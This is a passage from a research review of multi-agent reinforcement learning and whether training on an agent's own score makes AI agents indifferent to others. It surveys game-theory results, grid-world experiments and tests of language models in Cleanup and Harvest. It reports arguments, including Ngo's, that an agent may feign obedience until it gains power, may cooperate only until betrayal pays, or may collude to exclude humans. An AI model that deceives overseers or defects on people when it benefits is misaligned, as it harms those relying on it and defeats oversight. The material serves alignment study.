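Even when the condition holds, the population shifts towards cooperation but stops before reaching full cooperation. In the two-round case, this happens because the variance that made cooperation worthwhile shrinks as agents crowd together near full cooperation. Russell and colleagues also modelled the randomness of learning, which can create variance that was not there at the start. In their simulations, with *b* = 3 and a cost of only 0.1, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors, even though its initial variance was 0.05, below the 0.067 that the formula for average behaviour requires. In another simulation, every agent started with the same policy, and a higher learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative cluster.

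Cooperation in this model is instrumental by construction. The agent's reward contains only its own points, and cooperating benefits it only by letting it keep co-players. Under the formula, an agent that cooperates in the last round loses *c* and gains nothing. These agents still cooperate in the last round as often as in the first because they use a single probability of cooperating for all rounds. An agent that could count rounds would learn to defect in the last one.

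### Where the assumptions matter

The theorems on extortion concern average payoffs over an endless game. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round, an extortioner has no future cooperation to withhold. The number of players also matters, because with only two, an agent's next move can reward or punish exactly the player whose behaviour it wants to change. In a larger group, according to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, a single player has very limited control over the others, especially when players make mistakes.

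The extortioner also needs to know what its co-player values. Suppose the co-player resents being behind, counting each point of the extortioner's lead as a loss of *m* points. Against factor 3 the lead is 1.6*q*, so the payoff as the co-player values it is 1 + 0.8*q* − 1.6*mq*. If *m* is more than 0.5, the co-player does best by always defecting, and the extortioner gets 1. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people who knew they were playing a program eventually cooperated about as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one.

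A repeated game between two players with two actions each has only four possible outcomes per round, so a strategy that depends only on the previous round can be written as four probabilities. Bargaining in ordinary language has no such fixed set of outcomes. Agents can make offers and threats, and may disagree about whether a message was cooperative. Extortion and generosity are still possible, but none of these proofs gives a method for calculating a strategy that guarantees a particular split in that setting.

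The results are also of little use for predicting which strategy a trained network will reach. In the evolutionary simulations, a new strategy can appear anywhere in the space of possible strategies and take over if it scores well. Gradient training moves a network in small steps from its starting point, and the designers choose its co-players and decide when those co-players learn. A naive learner that starts among unresponsive co-players moves towards defection, even though generosity would earn more in the long run, because no small step towards generosity raises its score.

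## The argument that selection favours indifference to others, and the replies

In large simulated populations, generous strategies outlasted extortionate ones only because they earned more. Several writers on AI safety see a similar logic in training as a whole. If an agent learns from nothing but its own score, they expect it to end up indifferent to everyone else, however cooperative it looks. None of them sets out every step, but together their arguments come to this:

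1. Training keeps the behaviour that scores well.
2. Where co-players affect an agent's score, an agent that models and steers them scores better than one that does not.
3. Concern for co-players adds nothing to the score beyond what reciprocity already secures.
4. Training therefore produces an agent that cooperates only while cooperation pays.
5. Humans who deal with such an agent are simply further co-players, so it treats them in the same way.

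The step to the conclusion about cooperation is weaker than it looks. If concern for others has no effect on an agent's score, training tends neither to produce it nor to remove it. Training tends to remove it only when concern lowers the score. This happens in an announced last round, where a selfish agent defects for an extra point and an agent that gives enough weight to its co-player's points keeps cooperating. The selfish agent's policy must also be able to distinguish the last round from the others. So the argument applies fully only to capable agents whose training includes occasions when betrayal raises their score.

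### What training on scores selects

Reinforcement learning selects for behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. Safety researchers often discuss one such motive, the pursuit of reward for its own sake, because it is simple and involves no unnecessary reasoning on the way to a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that other goals have the same two properties, so researchers cannot identify the motive from high scores alone.

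The diversity of training tasks may affect which motive training selects. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. By the same logic, an agent that plays one bargaining game could do well with a fixed habit of fair division, while an agent that plays thousands of different games would gain more from working out what earns reward in each one. However, this result comes from a model and does not show how diverse real training must be.

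Ngo (2020) argues in *Multi-agent safety* that much of the selection comes from outside the reward function. He considers agents that train together in a rich simulated world, where each agent's progress creates new problems for the others. Designers might reward them only for gathering virtual food, but to get more of it, the agents might learn to form coalitions, invent ways of communicating or work out the physics of their world. Ngo expects their most intelligent behaviour to come from these interactions, and motives that helped in almost every situation, such as amassing resources, to become deeply rooted.

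Ngo then imagines giving such an agent a little extra training for the job of chief executive, in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent could give up its goal of amassing resources, or it could conclude that the best way to amass them later is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely, because it takes one additional inference, whereas giving up the goal means undoing something that very long training had repeatedly reinforced.

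Ngo's remedy is to introduce human instructions into the simulated world early on, with large rewards for obeying them, and to make many of them conflict with what the agents already want. One commenter objected that the agents might learn to obey only because obedience helps them survive and gain resources. Ngo shared this concern but hoped that starting the instructions earlier, perhaps a fifth of the way through training rather than at the very end, would make a large difference. Another commenter pointed out a problem specific to groups. If agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", which puts pressure on the others to distrust any instruction that departs from the usual format.

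If scores determine which dispositions survive, agents that start with different dispositions should become alike after enough of the same training, and should stay alike in new situations. But if early dispositions survive even where they lower the score, the claim that training keeps whatever scores well is too strong. Ngo's example of rooted motives suggests that the order of training matters as well as the reward.

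### Modelling others without caring about them

Whether training rewards skill at modelling and steering co-players depends on the game. In some repeated games, a simple rule such as tit-for-tat does nearly as well as a detailed model of the co-player. One can test whether modelling helps by withholding information about the co-player from an agent. The modelling helped if the agent's score drops, but not if a fixed rule scores just as well.

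Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that understanding others is separate from sympathising with them. Someone who sees Ahmed standing in a queue learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queueing will get it for him. The observer will act on this only if they already want ice cream or already care about Ahmed. Hunters and soldiers use their understanding of others' desires and beliefs to kill them.

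Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, finds it plausible that people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining another person's pain can be painful. A network in which quite different parts serve the function of pain might never make that connection. In a reply, a reviewer of posts on shard theory, an account of how learning builds up an agent's values, treats this as a design constraint to be met. The reviewer also expects AI developers to make some similar design choices, partly because machine learning tends to produce easy shortcuts, such as reusing an agent's model of itself to model others. This shortcut would be accurate in self-play, where the co-player is a copy of the agent, but less accurate for modelling a human.

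### What concern could add to reciprocity

A concerned agent can earn as much as a selfish one that plays a best response, but it can earn more only if the co-player treats the two differently. If the co-player in a repeated game can observe only moves, a selfish agent can copy every profitable act of a concerned one and skip the unprofitable ones.

People have more than moves to go on. Soares states the opposing view himself before rejecting it: sociopathy has not taken over the human population, people can often sense who does not really care about them, and those who do not care do worse as a result. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma gives an idea of how good the detection must be. Suppose co-players cooperate with agents they believe to be concerned and defect against the rest. A concerned agent gets 3 points. An unconcerned one gets 4 if it passes as concerned and 1 if the co-player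 sees through it, so with a probability *s* of detection it averages

$$4(1-s) + s = 4 - 3s$$

If co-players never mistake a concerned agent for an unconcerned one, real concern yields a higher payoff once *s* exceeds one third, so detection does not have to be very reliable.

Soares answers that kindness was only one way to win trust. Our kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because they formed alliances more easily, but an agent could also win allies through a record of honesty, by letting others read its thinking, or by merging with them. The calculation partly supports him. The agent earns the 3 points because its co-player is confident that it will cooperate, and a selfish agent that could prove it had bound itself to cooperate would earn them too. It would then cooperate even when betrayal would score higher, but only because it was bound to. Critch, who in 2020 surveyed research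 areas for their value to human survival, likewise expects transparency between institutions that use AI to help those institutions cooperate, without supposing that they care about one another.

A simpler reply is that cooperation is often the best policy in repeated play. This is true, and it is enough for many purposes, but an agent that cooperates for this reason will do so only while it benefits, as the original argument concluded. How much this matters depends on the cases where cooperation is not the best policy. Byrnes considers an agent with a selfish interest in following norms in 95% of situations, and calls it a misconception that the agent would also follow them in the other 5%. His point is most convincing for agents that plan ahead and keep learning, because they can identify the exceptions. A policy too crude to distinguish the two kinds of situation will follow the norms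 in both.

Researchers could test the claim that concern adds nothing by giving some agents in a population an other-regarding reward, which partly depends on co-players' results, and comparing only the agents' own points. The claim survives if selfish agents earn at least as much, and fails if the other-regarding agents earn more and continue to do so after selfish agents have had time to learn to imitate them.

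### The comparison with human evolution

Selection has produced creatures that care about others, so the argument cannot be that it never does. The biologist William Hamilton gave a rule for when a gene for helping relatives spreads: the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, must exceed the cost to the helper. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, relatedness must be above one third, so the gene spreads when the help goes to full siblings (related by one half) but not when it goes to cousins (one eighth).

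Shared ancestry is one case of something more general. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* attributes human niceness mainly to an effect described by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread geographically, so individuals mostly meet others who behave as they do. Suppose a player meets its own type in a share *r* of its matches and a random member of the population in the rest. Cooperators then outscore defectors by

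$$3r - 1$$

which is the same threshold as Hamilton's, and the same as the responsiveness that makes cooperation pay in a repeated game. The difference is that these cooperators need no memory and expect nothing back. They help whoever they meet, and they spread because those they meet are mostly cooperators too. Selection can therefore favour cooperation that does not depend on the co-player's response.

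Training would have the same effect only if it took that correlation into account. If designers pair each policy with its own copies and keep the policies with the best totals, a cooperative policy earns 3 points a round and a selfish one earns 1, so the cooperative policy is kept. Naive learners in self-play, however, ignore the correlation. Any goodwill that arose from the pairing would also be towards copies. The commenter who cites Skyrms doubts that the effect carries over to humans, since a powerful AI would have little reason to regard its choices as correlated with ours.

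Soares accepts that people came to value kindness for its own sake, but thinks the way this happened depended on many details that another process would settle differently: how much of another's goals to adopt, how long patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating to mind. He also expects kindness to be fragile under reflection, because an agent might notice that its kindness conflicts with its abstract reasoning about games and replace it with another tool that serves the same purpose.

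The shard theory reviewer agrees that repeating the evolutionary search would be doomed, but sees no need to repeat it. The reviewer argues that, whatever the reasons altruism evolved, researchers can study the mechanism behind it in human brains and build something with a similar effect. An agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would also try to avoid changes to itself that it expected to destroy that value. The reviewer still thinks that getting an AI to care about others for their own sake is one of the hard parts of the problem. Another commenter suggested "niceness is contingent" as a better title, because niceness occurs often in nature, and a third wanted experiments to settle the matter.

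Much of this disagreement arises because some arguments compare training to evolution and others compare it to learning within a person's lifetime. Evolution shaped the brain's innate rewards, and each person then learns under those rewards. An agent that trains on its own score resembles the person, with a designer in the place of evolution. On that comparison, human kindness is good evidence that a learner with suitable innate rewards can come to care about others, but poor evidence that a learner with purely selfish rewards would.

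### What designers can choose

Designers could therefore reward concern for others. In a game with stated payoffs, this takes one line of code. An agent that adds a share *w* of its co-player's points to its own will cooperate in the one-round prisoner's dilemma whenever 3*w* is greater than 1, even though it has nothing to gain from the co-player's response.

A person's welfare is harder to build into a reward, because no score measures it directly. Byrnes discusses a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton to build rewards from measurable signals and adjust them using feedback from users. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. An agent good enough at maximising this reward could force the user to exercise under threat of death, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. It would be treating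 the user as a source of readings, even though the reward was meant to improve the user's fitness.

Byrnes expects agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning to be indifferent to whether people live or die, and to cooperate only until betrayal serves them better. He allows for an exception if someone finds a reward function that leads agents to value empathy and norm-following for their own sake, as most people do. He thinks the human brain has such a reward function, but says that nobody yet knows how it works.

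Competition also limits what designers can choose. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI products plausibly meet all three, since companies adapt existing models, imitate the successful ones and drop the rest. If a ruthless negotiating agent wins better contracts, buyers may prefer it to a considerate one, whatever its designers intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes selection pressures among its risk factors. But buyers also want an agent that treats them well, and laws can penalise ruthlessness. People on the other side of the deal, who did not choose the agent, have the least protection.

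The claim that designers can prevent indifference would be stronger if agents rewarded for benefiting others kept protecting people's interests after the measurements of those interests became inaccurate, and weaker if the agents followed the measurements instead.

### Starting from human text

In most of these arguments, the agent starts with no dispositions. A language model, however, first learns to predict human writing, and developers then usually train it towards a chosen character, such as an honest and considerate one. By the time it plays its first bargaining game, it already has habits of fairness, and some of its habits may reflect concern for others.

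Byrnes accepts much of this. A model that learns to predict the next word also learns to produce it, so it picks up human behaviour directly, without needing a reason to imitate anyone. He therefore treats the apparent niceness of language models as some real evidence that they are nice. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) repeats that systems which imitate humans are not ruthless by default. But Byrnes thinks imitation cannot carry a system far beyond human knowledge, and that any system that goes that far will have to search for actions that bring about chosen outcomes. He expects such a system to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

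To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and finding that they have built a new science. To do so, they would have needed some way to select which ideas to keep. He argues that only testing ideas by their results could do this reliably for so long, and that the influence of the original human text would fade as the results accumulated.

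One commenter objected that language models might pursue results and still keep human-like goals, because they would start by imitating people, who invent things without becoming ruthless. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how companies train language models, which weakens Byrnes's claim that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation. This growth gives the optimists limited support, because it shows that language models need not stay close to human text but also exposes them to more of the training that Byrnes fears. The commenter expected developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

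Ngo's point about rooted motives has the opposite implication here. If a short final stage of training seldom removes what a long earlier stage instilled, then considerate habits learned from human text should also be hard to remove. But human text is not uniformly considerate, and Hammond and colleagues count human data as another possible source of undesirable dispositions. One test would be to train a language model for its own score and check at intervals whether it still gives up points to spare a co-player that cannot respond. The selection argument would be supported if the model did this steadily less often, and weakened if it continued.

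### Humans as further co-players

Critch thinks multi-agent reinforcement learning could be dangerous even if the agents are not selfish. He gave the field 2 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave research on making AI systems interpretable 8. He expects companies to use multi-agent methods mostly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He thinks the most useful projects get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because conflicts between fleets could harm bystanders. But he adds that agents that cooperate well with each other could exclude humans and gradually replace them. He gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value, because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

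Reciprocity protects people only as long as they have something to offer or withhold. If a person's cooperation is worth *b* to an agent whose own cooperation costs *c*, and the person's responsiveness is *r*, cooperating pays when

$$rb > c$$

With *b* at 3 and *c* at 1, the threshold is one third. If machines come to do most of what people do and *b* drops to 1.25, the person must be more than 80% responsive. If *b* falls below 1, the agent loses by cooperating, however much the person reciprocates. Kinship does not favour cooperation with people either, because they are not copies of the agent, though other AI systems may be.

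The main reply is that people have power over agents that ordinary co-players lack. They write the laws, own the computers and decide which agents to train and run, so an agent's treatment of them can affect its future even when their labour is worth little to it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) sets out a research programme on what cooperation requires: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions that support all three. Such arrangements can keep cooperation in an agent's interest without anyone having to establish what the agent cares about. They also have the weakness that Critch describes, since the same abilities would help agents collude against people.

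An agent trained only among other agents might also treat humans differently from those agents, especially if it began as a language model trained on a great deal of text about people. Researchers could test this by having it interact with people who can reward and punish it, then removing that power. If its treatment of them worsens as much as its treatment of a program that loses the same power, then the agent treats humans as it does any other co-player.

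## Experiments with small networks that ignore each other's learning

Arguments about what training selects are easiest to check when researchers control an agent's whole environment. From 2017 onwards, several groups trained small neural networks to play simple games with one another, mostly in grid worlds where the agents gather food or hunt. Each network was a naive learner, meaning that it treated the others as a changing part of its environment. The researchers could make food scarcer, make attacks more effective or change the reward, then train again and see what changed. The experiments are therefore good evidence about causes, although the networks were tiny by current standards.

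### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but the members of a fishing village cooperate through many small decisions over a season, and they have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed modelling such situations as sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games where whole policies, rather than single actions, count as cooperating or defecting.

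To find out whether a game qualifies, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents in conditions that made them cooperative and others in conditions that made them defect. They then paired the policies in every combination and recorded the average returns: *R* for each of two cooperators, *P* for each of two defectors, *T* for a defector that meets a cooperator, and *S* for that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if

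$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The third condition means that steady cooperation yields more reward than taking turns exploiting each other. Leibo and colleagues call *T* > *R* greed and *P* > *S* fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and two hits take the co-player out of the game for a while. A hit changes neither agent's points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired more when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents that gave most weight to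 future rewards did not learn to attack.

In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third player. When either touches the prey, each hunter within a certain distance gets points, and more points if both are there. Joint captures became more common when Leibo and colleagues raised the bonus for hunting together or the distance. Some agents learned to meet first and then chase the prey, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for the other hunter.

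Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but network size had opposite effects on aggression and lone hunting. The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units. Larger networks fired more often in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its co-player, but to attack it must aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone without paying attention to its co-player, but hunting together requires coordination. In both games, the extra capacity helped agents learn the behaviour that depended on the co-player, whether hostile or friendly. These results fit the claim that training can reward skill at dealing with others, but not the stronger claim that more capable learners are generally more aggressive.

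More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, attacked more in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, even though a high discount factor favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, an attack takes time now, but the attacker benefits later, when it has the apples to itself.

In both games, an agent's reward did not include its co-player's points. An attacker in Gathering benefits only from getting its co-player out of the way. A hunter that waits beside the prey benefits from what its co-player does, so the friendlier behaviour comes closer to instrumental treatment. Agents trained with a smaller bonus hunted alone more often, which suggests that the cooperation depended on the payoff. A stricter test would remove the bonus after training and check whether the pair still wait for each other.

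### Guilt and envy as rewards

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced two five-player games that became standard in the field. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if someone clears waste from a separate body of water. An agent cannot collect apples while cleaning, so each agent gains more if others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if three or more apples surround it, a 0.5% chance if there is one, and no chance if there are none. All the agents benefit if they leave some apples unpicked, but each agent gains immediately by taking them.

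A table of payoffs becomes unwieldy with five players, so Hughes and colleagues plotted what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. This plot is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. To get reliable defectors in Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward. The diagrams confirmed that both games are social dilemmas. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same structure when people played Cleanup.

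Agents that trained on their own points alone failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the points agent *i* has just earned, *N* is the number of players, and *e* is a running total in which older points gradually fade. The α term penalises being behind and the β term penalises being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt, and got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With those weights and five players, an agent loses 12.5 on a step where it trails one co-player by 10 and is level with the rest, but only 0.125 if it leads that co-player by 10.

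Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently did large amounts of cleaning and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help there, because punishing a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It fined the others with a beam that took 1 point from itself and 50 from its target, which taught them not to overharvest. The group lost a large part of its gains to these fines.

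Envy makes an agent's reward depend on its co-players' results, but the reward rises when richer co-players lose points. The other agents restrained themselves only because of the fines. In versions of Harvest where the beam temporarily removes a player instead of fining it, the apples can survive without any restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents learned to knock out competitors, so fewer were left to pick the apples.

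The new rewards also made learning easier. An agent experiences the effects of overharvesting only much later, but it receives the guilt or envy signal soon after one player gets ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed that signal, its benefit disappeared. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving agents earlier feedback about their own long-term losses.

A smaller experiment separates regard from reciprocity more clearly. Two players sit in separate rooms, and all the apples are in the left one. The left player can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the right player, who cannot reward or punish the left player. Selfish agents did not press the button, but guilty agents often did, even though pressing it could only lower their own points. In another version, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, again without gaining any.

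In Cleanup, guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group was guilty, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". A selfish agent in a group of guilty ones can stay in the orchard and eat the apples that grow because the others clean.

### When everyone is an altruist

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave different agents in the same population different degrees of concern. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses a preferred division of rewards as an angle. The actual division is

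$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players. An agent's training reward is then

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta(R)\big|$$

with *w* setting how much the preference counts. A selfish agent has a target angle of 0°, a prosocial agent, which prefers equal shares, has 45°, and an altruist, which prefers that the others get everything, has 90°. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. The table shows each group's total return, followed by an equality score that is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

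| Population | HarvestPatch: return, equality | Cleanup: return, equality |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588, 0.90 | −10, 0.16 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 666, 0.97 | 1, 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553, 0.29 | 564, 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168, 0.76 | 1,939, 0.87 |

Altruists produced much more than selfish agents, but a few of them collected most of it. Some agent has to eat the apples even when every agent wants the others to have them. Most of the altruists specialised in serving the group, while a few specialised in taking, despite their altruistic preference. Mixed populations largely avoided this inequality. Across all the HarvestPatch populations, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed groups and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 in mixed groups and 4.2 in uniform ones. Within two mixed populations that McKee and colleagues studied closely, agents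 with higher angles cleaned more and left the last apple in a patch alone more often.

The formula rewards a particular division of points rather than the co-players' welfare. A group in which everyone gets 1 apple meets the 45° target as well as one in which everyone gets 100. This may help explain why the prosocial groups earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a much faster implementation of these games, include a more direct alternative called reward exchange:

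$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its *n* − 1 co-players. With five agents and *s* at one half, an agent receives 0.5 when it eats an apple and 0.125, a quarter as much, when a co-player eats one.

Sharing rewards completely does not prevent one-sided results either. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) trained four agents in Cleanup on a collective objective, and one learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. The total reward can be high even when the cleaner gets far less than its share. A method that accounted for conflicts between the individual and collective objectives raised the return of the worst-off agent.

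### Moral rewards and the choice of partner

The agents in these grid worlds could not choose whom to play with. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let 16 agents choose partners for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the familiar payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent saw only what every other agent had done in its last move. Selfish agents trained on their points, while moral agents trained on one of these rewards instead:

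| Moral type | Reward for each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own points plus the co-player's points |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting against a co-player that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the two scores divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Four antisocial types had the opposite aims, such as minimising the joint score or defecting as often as possible. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type, and trained for 30,000 episodes.

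Only the utilitarian reward always increases with a co-player's payoff. Cooperating always adds 2 points to the joint score, so a utilitarian agent does best by cooperating, even with a defector. The equality reward is at its maximum of 1 whether both agents cooperate and score 3 each or both defect and score 1 each. Accordingly, populations with a utilitarian or kind majority ended with about 70% cooperation, while those with an equality-seeking majority achieved much of their equality by defecting together.

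The norm-following agents cooperated but ended up with the lowest game scores of any type. Their rule was meant to protect cooperators. It punished an agent only for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest way to obey it was to avoid cooperators and choose partners that defected. The norm-followers learned to do this, and antisocial agents exploited them.

Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, and often chose norm-following or kind partners that were easy to exploit. Tennant and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which partner choice led a purely selfish population to cooperate. In a mixed population, an agent that defects can still find partners. Even among a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent's cooperation fell to about 10%. It cooperated almost half the time among equality-seeking agents, which cooperated about half the time.

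This is close to a direct test of whether concern for others earns an agent more points than reciprocity alone. The selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more than the considerate ones. But the agents saw only one past move, so they could not recognise concern in a partner and reward it.

### What a changed reward shows

If agents with a new reward behave differently and everything else stays the same, the reward caused the difference. But researchers wrote the regard for others into that reward. The result shows that a network can learn to act on such a reward, but not that training an agent on its own score would produce regard for others. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion would appear in agents whose rewards evolved.

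Their results and those of Tennant and colleagues suggest that groups of considerate agents can earn more than groups of selfish ones, but that a considerate agent among selfish agents often earns less than they do. Selection between whole groups might therefore favour concern for others, while selection between individuals in the same group would work against it. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), in which a language model writes the agents' policies as code, makes a similar distinction, describing the cooperation it finds as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality".

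Including others' rewards in an agent's own reward does not guarantee that it will respond to their needs. McKee and colleagues note that agents with a shared reward often do the same helpful work however much their group changes. Such an agent may have learned a routine that served its old group, and pairing it with new co-players could reveal this.

### Unfamiliar co-players

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) turned that idea into a standard test. Melting Pot places trained agents with unfamiliar co-players in about 85 situations, including some that seem to call for trust, reciprocity or forgiveness. In a later contest, the organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 held-out situations.

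*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined why some entries won. It used a statistical model to estimate how well each entry did in situations that required a particular social ability and in situations that required none. The high-scoring entries stood out most where no social ability was required, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winner's designers had written its policy by hand for the specific environments. Some abilities mattered in only a few situations, so the estimates for them are uncertain. Still, a high score with strangers is poor evidence of a cooperative disposition if much of it comes from situations that do not require cooperation.

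None of these small networks had language, knowledge of people or a character from earlier training. Experiments with them can show what a reward does to a learner that starts almost from nothing, but not whether habits learned from human text would last under the same reward. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with new maps and hidden rules. The models received no training in the games and played five trials of up to 400 steps each. Each model carried a short list of its own lessons from one trial to the next, and the test software added a record of the rules that model had discovered and summaries of the earlier trials.

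In teams of five copies of the same model, cleaning usually became concentrated among fewer agents as the trials went on. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Every team eventually ran out of apples in Harvest, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept them growing much longer than the other models did.

Guo and colleagues then had five different models play together. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning after noticing that another agent never did, while two of the other models almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow because the others took them, writing, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

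Claude's cleaning could also have been in its own interest, although it looks like self-sacrifice. In a separate check with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Guo and colleagues told some agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. A single cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector did when all five defected, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. An agent that expects nobody else to clean can therefore gain by cleaning, even if the others gain more. Giving up restraint in Harvest also fits self-interest, although an agent that valued others' apples slightly less than its own might have done the same. The evidence covers only three sets of hidden rules for each game. A clearer test would be to give the agent its own supply of apples that did not depend on the river and see whether it still cleaned for the others.

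## Experiments with small networks that shape each other's learning

The networks that learned to play Gathering and Cleanup did not account for their co-players' learning. Other researchers have built agents that do, and have tested them mainly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Almost all of these agents train only on their own points, so if they cooperate, they do so because each gains by influencing the other.

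Most of the experiments use a version of the game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, instead of 3. Each player gets 0 a round if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent can therefore average more than 1.5 a round only if its co-player averages less than the 0 it could guarantee by always defecting.

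### LOLA: anticipating one update

At each update, a LOLA agent predicts the co-player's next naive update, calculates how its own policy would change that update, and adjusts its policy to its own benefit. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs with each kind of pair. Pairs of naive learners ended up averaging 0.02 points a round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When they had to estimate their updates from sampled games, that probability fell to 66% and their average score to 0.83. Nobody had programmed them to reciprocate, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning,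 that Foerster and colleagues did not expect tit-for-tat to appear.

When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, the LOLA agent scores 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46. The naive learner does much better than it would against another naive learner, but worse than it would under mutual cooperation. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's score against either type of co-player, from 0.01 to 0.72 against a naive learner and from 0.46 to 0.96 against a LOLA agent. Anticipating a LOLA update from the co-player, instead of a naive one, brought no further gain.

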